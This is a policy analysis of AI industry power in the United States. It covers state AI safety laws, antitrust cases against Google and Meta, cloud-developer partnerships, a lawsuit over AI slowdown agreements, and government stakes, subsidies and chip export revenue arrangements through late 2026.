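In 2025 opponents of state AI laws turned to Congress, and the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws as part of Trump's main tax and spending bill. OpenAI and Google wanted the ban, arguing that a patchwork of state laws would stifle innovation, while Anthropic opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Issue One, a group that campaigns against money in politics, found that eight technology companies spent $36 million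 on federal lobbying, across all subjects, in the first half of that year.

Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to the ban, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise had collapsed the day before and even Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was certain to lose. Still, the companies failed despite having a friendly president, a Republican majority in both houses and a bill that Congress was determined to pass. Later attempts to get a ban through Congress also failed.

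Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. Wiener had left out the vetoed bill's audits and new liability. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI had asked Newsom to let developers comply by following federal or European arrangements, and several technology trade groups opposed the bill.

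New York's RAISE Act was similarly diluted. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million before signing the bill in December, and brought most of the text into line with California's law. New York still gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version, although a fund financed by OpenAI's president was by then running advertisements against the bill's sponsor.

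About a week before Hochul signed, Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. It told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with burdensome rules. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* notes that Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had opposed state regulation. Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, says Google, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft have also pushed for preemption. The order gave these companies part of what Congress had refused them. It could deter states from passing new laws, but a president cannot repeal existing ones.

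### The federal bills of late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three main proposals for frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests and let the government block dangerous models. Leading the Future most wants Congress to override stronger state laws, and none of the proposals would do that.

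The FRONTIER Act, from the Democratic representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

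These proposals have much in common with Amodei's, which will strengthen the suspicion that Anthropic is writing its own rules. But many voters were also asking Schiff and Trahan for something similar, and liability and resident inspectors would be costly for Anthropic itself. A leaked draft or a record of meetings would be better evidence of who influenced whom than similar ideas are.

### Safety laws and concentration

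Almost all these measures deal with safety or with which government may regulate it. Their effects on concentration are mostly indirect.

| Measure | Bearing on concentration of power |
|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Spared developers of cheaper models; planned a public computing cluster |
| Ban on state AI laws (removed 2025) | Would have taken power from the states without putting federal rules in their place |
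| SB 53 (law) | Keeps its main duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue; protects whistleblowers; plans a public computing cluster |
| RAISE Act (law) | Also aims its main duties at large developers |
| Executive order (December 2025) | Shifts power from the states to the president |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Would give a federal agency power to block models |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Approval before release could keep new competitors out |
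| SAFE AI Act (proposed) | Limits on pace could help or hinder followers, depending on whom they bind |

SB 53 does more than any other law in force to limit the concentration of power. Its whistleblower rules give some protection to employees who report that their leaders are concealing a danger, and developers must tell the state about catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These requirements slightly limit founders' control over their own companies. The public computing cluster could help universities and small firms, but the law only starts the planning, and California would still have to fund it.

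None of the measures limits a developer's market share, separates cloud providers from model developers or changes who controls a company. Public First could therefore win every fight it has chosen and still leave the same few companies at the frontier. If the MONITOR Act became law, those companies would pose less risk to the public, but any newcomer would have to satisfy an agency to compete with them.

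### Divided companies and an absent federal law

The industry was divided in every main fight, usually with Anthropic on one side and OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz on the other. Such divisions help lawmakers who want to regulate, because when one frontier developer says it can accept a rule, its competitors find it harder to argue that the rule would destroy the industry. The wealthier coalition did not reliably win. It got the SB 1047 veto, but it lost the vote on preemption and had to accept SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Both were weaker than their sponsors first wanted.

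This evidence supports pluralism more than it supports the view that a single business interest controls the state. But it is limited, because all these fights were over measures the companies could tolerate. No legislature came close to voting on a bill to break up a frontier developer or to force cloud companies to sell their stakes in one, so nobody knows how the companies would fare if they were united. Bachrach and Baratz would have pointed to this gap. The companies may have kept such bills off the agenda, or lawmakers may never have wanted them.

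Both funds promote AI and are financed by technology money. A Manhattan voter who wanted AI companies to be smaller, not just safer, could not have learned from either fund's ads which candidate agreed.

The lack of a federal law suits some parts of the industry better than others. It suits a developer that wants no rules, but not Leading the Future, because California and New York now in effect set the minimum for every developer that does business there. Anthropic won when preemption failed, but it did not get the federal testing regime it wanted.

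It is also unclear how much lobbying contributed to the bills' failure. Only about 2% of bills in recent Congresses have become law. If three AI bills each had that chance, all three would fail 94% of the time without any lobbying against them. If lobbying halved the chance to 1%, all three would fail 97% of the time. A bill's failure is therefore very weak evidence that lobbying caused it.

Opponents of a bill also have the advantage that Baumgartner and his colleagues described. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the midterms that no AI regulation can pass without 60 votes in the Senate. Preemption would also need 60 votes. When the new Congress meets in January, the most likely route to 60 votes is a bargain in which the industry accepts federal testing and its critics give up some state laws. The terms of that bargain would reveal more about the companies'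 power than their record so far. If Congress barred the states from acting and adopted only voluntary commitments like those in September's White House accord, Leading the Future's donors would have got most of what they paid for.

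## Competition law enforcement against technology companies

The American government can act against a monopoly in AI without a new AI law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, such as price-fixing. Section 2 forbids companies from gaining or protecting a monopoly by shutting out competitors, although a company may lawfully become dominant by selling a better product. A judge who finds a violation can order the company to change its contracts, share its assets or split up. The outcomes of these cases are the closest test of whether a state can reduce market concentration.

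### Standard Oil, AT&T and Microsoft

The federal government sued Standard Oil in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order to dissolve it. By then its share of American oil refining had already fallen from about 90% to about 64%, partly because new oil fields in Texas and elsewhere supplied its competitors. The break-up did little at first to disperse control. The order created 34 companies but gave every shareholder a stake in each. John D. Rockefeller, who had owned about a quarter of Standard Oil, now owned about a quarter of each successor and grew much richer as their share prices rose. Most of the successors kept to their own regions for years before they competed seriously.

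The case against AT&T took longer but had a faster effect. AT&T owned most local telephone networks, and its long-distance competitors had to connect through them. The Department of Justice sued in 1974, and a 1982 settlement transferred the local networks to seven regional companies in 1984. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% to roughly half by the mid-1990s. Later mergers undid much of the split, bringing four of the seven regional companies together under the AT&T name and two others into Verizon. The breakup is the most useful precedent for AI because it separated the local networks, a scarce input, from a long-distance business that competed with the networks' other customers. Cloud companies that also develop models are in a similar position, since they sell computing power to competing developers.

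In 1998 the Department of Justice and 20 states sued Microsoft for using its Windows monopoly to suppress a competing web browser, Netscape. A judge ordered the company's break-up in 2000. In 2001 an appeals court upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly but cancelled the break-up. The new Bush administration then stopped seeking a break-up and settled. Windows still ran more than 90% of personal computers ten years later. Microsoft's browser lost its lead, however, and some scholars think the case made the company too cautious to obstruct young rivals such as Google. Others think the web and smartphones would have weakened Microsoft anyway.

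### Google's search monopoly and the arrival of AI

The Department of Justice and 11 states sued Google in October 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google was paying Apple, Samsung, Mozilla and others to make it the default search engine on their phones and browsers. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that these contracts illegally protected a monopoly, because they denied competitors the queries needed to improve their search engines. The first Trump administration brought the case, the Biden administration took it to trial and the second Trump administration argued for the remedy, so both parties evidently wanted to restrain Google.

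Mehta set out the remedies in September 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025).

| What the government asked for | What Mehta decided |
|---|---|
| Sale of the Chrome browser | Refused |
| Possible later sale of the Android operating system | Refused |
| Ban on paying to be the default | Refused for now |
| Ban on exclusive contracts | Granted, and extended to Google's AI products |
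| Search data for competitors | Granted in a narrower form |
| Search results for competitors to display | Granted, largely on ordinary commercial terms |
| Notice of Google's investments | Refused |

The judge in the Google search case wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". At the first trial, no witness had called AI products a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did. Because of AI, the remedy was widened to bar Google from signing exclusive deals for its Gemini app and to let AI companies apply for its search data. But AI also helped Google keep its most valuable competitive tool, paying to be the default search engine.

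Those payments came to more than $26 billion in 2021. The government's economist predicted that a ban could shift 31% of queries to competitors, but Mehta found this prediction too speculative. He expected many phone makers to keep Google as the default anyway, because their customers prefer it. Google would then get the same traffic without paying for it. Mozilla testified that losing the money could put its Firefox browser out of business. Mehta also thought a ban was less necessary than before, because investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI companies that might one day compete with Google for default positions. He said he would reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

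This reasoning gives a monopolist an incentive to share its profits with other companies. The more it shares, the more harm a court would do by stopping the payments, and the more witnesses would testify against stopping them. Lindblom thought markets automatically punish reforms that threaten investment. Here the judge considered such damage in advance and chose not to stop the payments.

*Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* (Cooper, 2025) objects that the remedy does not meaningfully address the conduct at the centre of the case. *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (Sharma, 2026) doubts that AI companies can outbid Google, and points out that Apple agreed to build Gemini into Siri shortly after the final judgment. *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies* (Melamed, 2025) defends Mehta's refusal to order a break-up. Melamed is persuasive about Chrome, which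 Google had not used to break the law, but the critics have the better argument about payments, which made the illegal contracts so attractive.

Competitors have had to wait for the rest of the remedy. The court's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires Google to let them use its search results for up to 40% of their American queries in the first year. The cap falls over five years so that they build their own search engines. In May 2026, Mehta refused to suspend the data-sharing order during Google's appeal, because any sharing was still months away (Business Standard, *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case*). The preparations were still delayed at the end of October (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*).

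*DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in November the technical committee overseeing the remedy told Mehta that AI companies could receive Google's search results while Google blocked their use for "grounding", which means basing a model's answers on retrieved information. Grounding is probably what an AI company would most want the results for.

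Google has twice cited the rise of AI to argue for a weaker remedy. It told Judge Mehta that competition in AI was too intense to justify strong measures. In its appeal, it argues that AI companies should receive no data because their products "did not even exist" in the period the case covers, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). The government has asked the appeals court to consider a payment ban after all, as Perlman (2026) reported in *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*. The court will hear arguments in January 2027, more than six years after the complaint.

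### Advertising, social networks and delay

Google also lost a case about the software that websites use to sell advertising space, and again avoided a break-up. In September 2026, Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to make Google sell its advertising exchange. She instead ordered the company to work with competing tools and stop favouring its own, under six years of supervision, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). By then much of the business had moved elsewhere. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* reports that traditional display advertising, the main subject of the remedy, fell from more than 40% of impressions bought through Google's AdWords in 2019 to 11% in 2025. OpenAI was also building an advertising business inside ChatGPT.

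The case against Meta failed because the market had changed. In December 2020, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company of keeping a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC had reviewed the Instagram purchase when it was made and allowed it. In the suit, it argued that Facebook and Instagram competed only with Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. In his *Memorandum Opinion* of November 2025, Judge James Boasberg wrote that the distinction between social networking and social media had broken down since the suit began. He found that Meta competed with TikTok and YouTube and had no monopoly.

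The FTC could not win by proving that Meta had been a monopolist in 2012. Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025) explains that under the statute the agency used, a court can stop only conduct that is breaking the law or is about to. The FTC has appealed (Associated Press, *FTC says it will appeal Meta antitrust decision*, 2026), and the D.C. Circuit will hear both the Meta and Google cases in January (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 2026).

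Suppose there is a 15% chance each year that a market changes enough to invalidate the government's description of it. A case that takes five years then has a 44% chance of reaching judgment with that description still valid (0.85⁵). If the yearly chance is 30%, as it might well be in AI, the case has a 17% chance. By comparison, China's competition authority fined Alibaba less than four months after announcing an investigation. Still, when a market changes this fast, competition may restrain a company without a court ruling. If TikTok really did take users from Meta, competition restrained Meta even though the FTC could not.

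The government's willingness to bring further cases is uncertain. The FTC chose to appeal, but the Department of Justice lost its antitrust chief in February 2026 and, according to The Legal 500, declined to challenge the merger of Paramount and Warner Bros., leaving 12 states to sue and then settle. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* counts five major federal cases against the largest technology platforms, including pending ones against Amazon and Apple. All five began over older businesses such as search, shopping and phones. The inquiry the FTC opened in September 2026 concerns consumer protection.

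### Partnerships outside merger law

Competition authorities have looked more closely at AI by examining deals between cloud companies and AI developers. Von Thun compared these deals to "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a small one before it becomes a threat. He thought the deals also gave cloud companies a fallback if their own models failed.

In January 2025 the FTC's technology staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. According to the staff, the partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment, and each cloud company also developed its own models. In return for investing, the cloud companies received shares of revenue and certain consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The staff warned that the deals could affect other companies'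 access to computing power and engineers, but did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

A cloud company can become an AI developer's main supplier and a large investor in it without a merger review, because merger law mostly covers deals that change who controls a company. In the European Union, a buyer must gain lasting "decisive influence". British law requires only "material influence", but the target must also have a large enough British turnover or market share. American law can apply to the purchase of a minority stake that may substantially lessen competition, but the duty to notify the government in advance applies mainly to large purchases of voting shares. Non-voting shares, loans that later convert into shares and ordinary contracts for computing power usually do not require notification.

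The British Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ran into these limits repeatedly:

- In September 2024 it found that Anthropic's British business was too small for it to investigate Amazon's investment.
- Two months later it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic.
- In March 2025, after 15 months, it decided that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained control, so there was no new merger to review.

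The best time to intervene in the OpenAI case was 2019, when few people would have thought the company worth investigating. The CMA's political circumstances also changed in January 2025, when the British government, which wanted regulators to promote growth, replaced the authority's chair with a former head of Amazon's British business. This does not show that politics decided the OpenAI case. OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive in 2023 without consulting Microsoft, which is fairly good evidence that Microsoft lacked control. But Microsoft then offered to hire him and his staff, and he was back at OpenAI within days, so Microsoft had plenty of influence.

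The European Commission also concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. The Commission tried to review Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, another AI developer, but the deal was too small to meet its thresholds. National authorities could not refer the deal to it either, because the EU's highest court ruled that they could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) did treat the hiring as a merger, but cleared it.

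Blocking the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers might not have reduced concentration. Amazon's and Google's money helped Anthropic become a serious competitor to OpenAI and to Google itself. Authorities might do better to challenge contract terms that tie a developer to one cloud or give the cloud company sensitive information about a competitor. They can do this under ordinary antitrust law, but they would have to prove harm in another long case.

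### Agreements to slow down

Competition law can also stop AI developers from agreeing to restrain themselves. When Amodei called for slower AI development on 12 September 2026, he asked the government to mediate talks between the companies or at least issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI answered that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption to start giving the public confidence in their safety. Amodei and Altman may have had different activities in mind, since sharing a test for dangerous behaviour carries little legal risk while agreeing to delay new models carries a great deal.

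Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the four companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would under competition, and that this would reduce the value of subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked for government support.

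The subscribers must first prove an agreement, and public praise for a proposal does not commit a company to any particular limit. The July statement may not help them, since American law protects companies that jointly petition the government. That protection dates from a 1961 case in which railways campaigned for laws against truckers, a rivalry Stigler also studied. The subscribers must also show that they lost something. The Legal 500 notes that another judge dismissed a consumer case against Google because the plaintiffs had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have been available.

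But if there was an agreement, safety may be a poor defence. In 1978 an engineers' society told the US Supreme Court that competition on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that nobody can justify restraining competition by arguing that competition is itself harmful.

A safety agreement is hard to tell from a cartel by looking at who gains. Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion a year while racing. If only one slows down, it earns $6 billion and its competitor earns $14 billion, so neither wants to go first. If both slow down, each spends less on computing and earns $12 billion. The agreement might prevent a disaster, but the developers would want it even if there were no danger. It could also entrench them, because regular talks would reveal each company's plans to the others and they could set terms that suit companies of their size. China Daily called the idea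 a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about safety agreements between AI developers, and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would leave courts free to punish a cartel that called itself a safety agreement. But it would not bind private plaintiffs, so developers who followed it could still face lawsuits like the one in September. Congress could solve this by protecting only agreements that are public, are open to newcomers, are supervised by an outside body and do not cover prices. A mandatory rule for every developer would remove the need for a private agreement, though the largest companies would then try to influence the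 rule.

### Rules set in advance

Narechania and Sitaraman think that antitrust is too slow for AI and that the Supreme Court has made the most relevant cases hard to win. One example is the price squeeze. Suppose a cloud company charges a developer $8 for the computing behind each unit of output, and sells the output of its own model for $7. If the developer matches that price, it loses at least $1 on every unit. In 2009 the Court rejected a similar claim by internet providers against AT&T because AT&T had no duty to sell them wholesale access. Injured developers may also be afraid to sue, since they could depend on the same cloud company for computing power.

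Narechania and Sitaraman's main alternative is structural separation, which would bar cloud companies from also owning models and applications. Their precedent is a 1906 law that stopped railways from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, so that they had no reason to favour their own cargo. Separation is also easier to enforce than an equal-access rule, because a regulator only has to check which businesses a company owns, rather than compare prices and service for every customer. The Google remedy supports this point, as a year after the judgment a committee was still working out what Google must share and with whom.

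Separation would have serious drawbacks. Google would have to split its cloud business from its models, and cloud companies would probably have to sell their stakes in developers, even though developers need huge sums for computing power. The boundary between the layers is also less stable than Narechania and Sitaraman assumed in 2024. SpaceX/xAI and Anthropic are now large cloud suppliers too, so the rule would restrict some of the companies it was meant to protect.

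Requiring equal access would be less disruptive, but it could conflict with safety if a developer had to serve every customer who could pay. Any such rule would need an exception for dangerous uses, and a company could abuse that exception to refuse a competitor. Price regulation would create the kind of agency that Stigler argued tends to serve the industry it regulates.

Narechania and Sitaraman also propose a public option, a government-run cloud that would compete with private ones. They warn that merely renting computing power for researchers from the largest companies would strengthen those companies. A public cloud for universities is affordable, but one that could train frontier models might not be. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 nearly equals the $52.7 billion that Congress set aside for the entire semiconductor programme in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. A public cloud on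 that scale would also give the government much more control over who can develop AI. Their proposal for a research cloud owned jointly by universities, nonprofits and the government would spread that control more widely, but it would be far too small to compete at the frontier.

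## Governments as investors, customers and hosts of the AI industry

A public cloud big enough to train frontier models is still a proposal, but the US government already supports private AI infrastructure with land, credit and tax relief. It also owns shares in some of the industry's suppliers and collects part of the revenue from certain chip sales. Chen also covers the government's support for exports of American AI systems. The orders and many of the contracts behind these measures are public, and they show how extensive the government's involvement is and how little money it has committed in some areas.

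### Land, credit and tax relief for data centres

In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14318, which offers large data centre projects faster permits, federal land and financial support. A project can qualify if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million or if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power. Officials can also designate other projects, but a small company building a modest facility would normally get nothing. The support can include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, in which a buyer commits in advance to purchase a project's output. The order sets no amount, and according to Chen, the White House had not said what it would offer as of January 2026.

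The government has given more definite help with permits and land. Federal agencies normally have to assess the environmental effects of projects in which they are closely involved. Trump told them to use existing exemptions for data centres and create new ones, which leaves residents fewer chances to object. The Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for AI data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. In his last week in office, President Biden had also ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI, so both parties have supported this part of the policy.

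Tax relief is worth more than any direct payment so far. Trump's exemption of computer equipment from his tariffs cost the government $19 billion in 2025, by one estimate Chen cites. Companies can also deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. A company that spends $1 billion on servers therefore saves $210 million in federal tax at once. If it spread the deduction evenly over five years, the savings would be worth about $181 million today, assuming a return of 8% a year, so deducting early gains it about $29 million, or 3% of the price.

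Chen argues that such measures pass the risks of AI spending to the public without a share of the rewards. That describes a loan guarantee well, since taxpayers pay if the borrower fails, but it fits an early tax deduction less well. Chen also accepts that the public sums are modest for now. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) puts AI infrastructure spending by the major American technology companies at about $420 billion in 2025. Even the whole tariff exemption, which also covers other computers, equals less than 5% of that. The companies would have built most of these data centres without public money, and they probably need the government more for permits and electricity.

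In October 2025 OpenAI urged the White House to work with Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. In *AI First*, Yau, Haugen and colleagues see the boom in data-centre construction as proof of how fast infrastructure can grow when the interests of the state and capital coincide.

### American AI for other countries

On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, on AI exports. Under the order, American companies propose "full-stack" packages, which combine chips, data systems, models and applications, and the Commerce Department selects some for special financing. The financing can include loans from the Export-Import Bank, and investment or political risk insurance from another federal agency. Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's AI Action Plan, said the primary purpose was to get AI data centres built in other countries.

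Officials can also make this help depend on whether the buyer's country has "pro-innovation" regulation. A government that wanted both American data centres and strict AI rules might then have to choose between them. The packages favour companies that can supply every layer or lead a group that does. A customer who buys the whole package will also find it harder to replace one part with a competitor's product.

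Gulf states have acquired financial interests in frontier AI developers before the United States has. MGX, a state-backed Abu Dhabi investment company, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly In Talks With UAE Funds For $30B Funding*. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that Emirati investors also joined OpenAI's November round, and that Humain, a Saudi state-owned company, invested $3 billion in xAI in February. In May 2025, less than a week after the Trump administration agreed to give the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia access to advanced American chips, OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt data centre cluster in Abu Dhabi.

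### Shares in Intel and smaller suppliers

The American government's largest share purchase in the AI industry has been in Intel, which designs and makes chips. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, or 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion. It used money that Congress had provided under the CHIPS Act, which was written as a programme of grants and loans. The government received no seat on the board and, according to Intel's announcement, will vote with the board on most matters, so its shares give it almost no say in how Intel is run.

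The Pentagon acts as investor, lender and customer to MP Materials, the largest American producer of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets. It paid $400 million for a 15% stake, which made it the largest shareholder, and lent the company $150 million. It also guaranteed a minimum price for some products and made a ten-year commitment to buy output from a new magnet factory. The company may not buy back its own shares, which pushes it to invest its profits.

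By late October 2026 the administration had announced 43 deals involving shares or rights to buy them, worth around $30 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Fourteen were in chips, at least 16 in metals and other materials, and nine in quantum computing. Analysts say the legal authority for many of the deals is untested. The government's Intel shares fell sharply from as much as $61 billion to about $41 billion. No deal gave the government shares in a frontier developer.

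Trump has taken a personal interest in the results. Reuters reported in May that he told Fortune he "should have asked for more" of Intel and that it should be the biggest company in the world. He also asked, "Do I get credit for it?"

### A quarter of Nvidia's Chinese sales

Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, has paid for permission to export. In April 2025 the Trump administration barred it from selling its H20 chip in China. Officials relented after Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from their sales there. In December, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Trump said the company could also sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the government.

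Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress on 1 December 2026 how he and Trump had bargained over a share of the company's China chip sales. Trump first demanded 50%, Huang suggested 15% and Trump decided on 25%, according to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026). Huang called access to the Chinese market "a big gift".

The US government could not charge Nvidia directly for exporting chips, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 law forbids fees for export licences, as Tom's Hardware's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees* explains. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the import tariff that Trump adopted instead in January 2026. Factories in Taiwan make the chips, but a licence for China requires independent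 testing in the United States. Nvidia pays the 25% tariff when the chips arrive for testing, then sends them on to China. Chips for American data centres, startups and researchers are exempt. The tariff's technical limits are so narrow that the law firm thinks it is meant for the H200 and one AMD chip.

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calls this an evasion of the Constitution. He says in The New Republic's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale* that Nvidia's general counsel had warned the company it could not legally just hand over its profits. Huang told Congress that Nvidia gave $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom before it received approval to sell the H200. Meeks has not produced evidence that the gift was a condition of the approval.

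The sums were fairly small. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. A quarter of that is $600 million. Nvidia has since stopped the shipments without explaining why. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, where the authorities want companies to use domestic chips.

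The government had restricted these exports to keep computing power from the Chinese military, and it now earns money each time it allows one. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, argues that controlled sales strengthen the American technology industry, which may be true. But nobody can tell from an approval whether that argument or the revenue persuaded him. Nvidia got the policy it had lobbied for but had to pay a quarter of the proceeds for it, so this is not a simple case of regulatory capture.

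Trump has influenced Nvidia without owning any of it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang resigned in November over a personal scandal and that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied its members directly. Trump has since said he is thinking about a government stake.

### Who proposed public stakes in frontier developers

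Buying shares in Intel helped a struggling company. In 2026 politicians and executives began to discuss public stakes in the industry's leaders.

| Proposer | Public share | Control | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Sanders | 50% of each large AI company | Votes and board seats | Bill introduced in June; not passed |
| OpenAI | 5% of OpenAI, and ideally of other developers | None specified | Preliminary talks reported in July; no deal |
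| President Trump | Unspecified | Unspecified | Says he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic |

Sanders would collect his half through a one-time tax paid in shares. Fortune (2026) reports that the bill covers AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. Sanders estimates that the fund would start at $7 trillion (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Paying out 5% a year would provide $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each American. Companies such as Google would also have to separate their AI business from their other businesses, which would end some of the vertical integration that competition law has left alone.

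Sam Altman of OpenAI visited Sanders and told him that he supported public ownership but not at 50%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *On public ownership in AI, Trump and Bernie Sanders find common ground* (2026). Trump said the same week that he was discussing a "partnership with the American public". The Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026) reports that this statement surprised some of the leading companies. OpenAI's 5% offer followed in July, while the White House was still deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favour (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026).

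Anthropic had held no such talks by July, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Axios expects any deal with the developers to need an act of Congress, because the CHIPS Act money that paid for the Intel stake was meant for semiconductors. Congress has shown little enthusiasm. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, said Sanders's plan sounded "communist" (Chalfant, 2026, *Sanders follows Trump toward government stakes in private firms*). The Congressional Research Service says companies might challenge the forced transfer as unconstitutional.

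### Public control or a conflict of interest

Sanders argues that shares would give the public a direct say. A seven-member commission would use its votes to block decisions that hurt people, without waiting for a regulator to write a rule or a court to enforce it. The president would have a limited choice of members, nominating them from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. However, a commission that wanted faster development could use the same votes to speed it up.

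Senator Angus King, an independent from Maine, objects that government ownership of a company creates a "built-in conflict of interest", because regulation might reduce the company's profits. His Democratic colleague Tim Kaine fears that officials would favour the government's own company when awarding contracts. *Government stakes in AI* (Chalfant, 2026) reports both concerns.

The size of the conflict depends on the size of the stake. The government already has an interest in companies' profits because it taxes them at 21%, so it takes $21 of every extra $100 in taxable profit. If it also owned 5% of a company, it would have a claim on 5% of the remaining $79, for a total of about $25. With a 50% stake, the total would be $60.50, nearly three times what it is now. By this measure, OpenAI's offer would barely increase the government's incentive to protect the industry as a whole, while Sanders's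 bill would increase it a great deal.

A tax falls on every profitable competitor, but a stake in OpenAI alone would give officials a reason to favor OpenAI. Sanders's proposal would avoid this by taking half of every large company. However, *AI*, a paper from the American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, argues that a government with directors at all the competing developers would have an incentive to manage them as one industry. American law forbids one person to sit on the boards of two competitors for much the same reason. The government might still want competition, because voters pay the companies' prices, but it would give up some profit to get it.

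Politicians may also respond to gains that hardly matter to the federal budget. A president who takes credit for a rising share price will be reluctant to approve a rule that could lower it. At least 105 members of Congress reported household investments in AI and its suppliers, worth between $75 million and $287 million in total, according to Common Dreams' *Amid Urgent Demand for Oversight, Analysis Details 105 US Lawmakers Personally Invested*. At least 44 of them sit on committees that handle AI-related legislation. Some heavily invested members have nevertheless supported stronger regulation.

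### How much growth depends on AI

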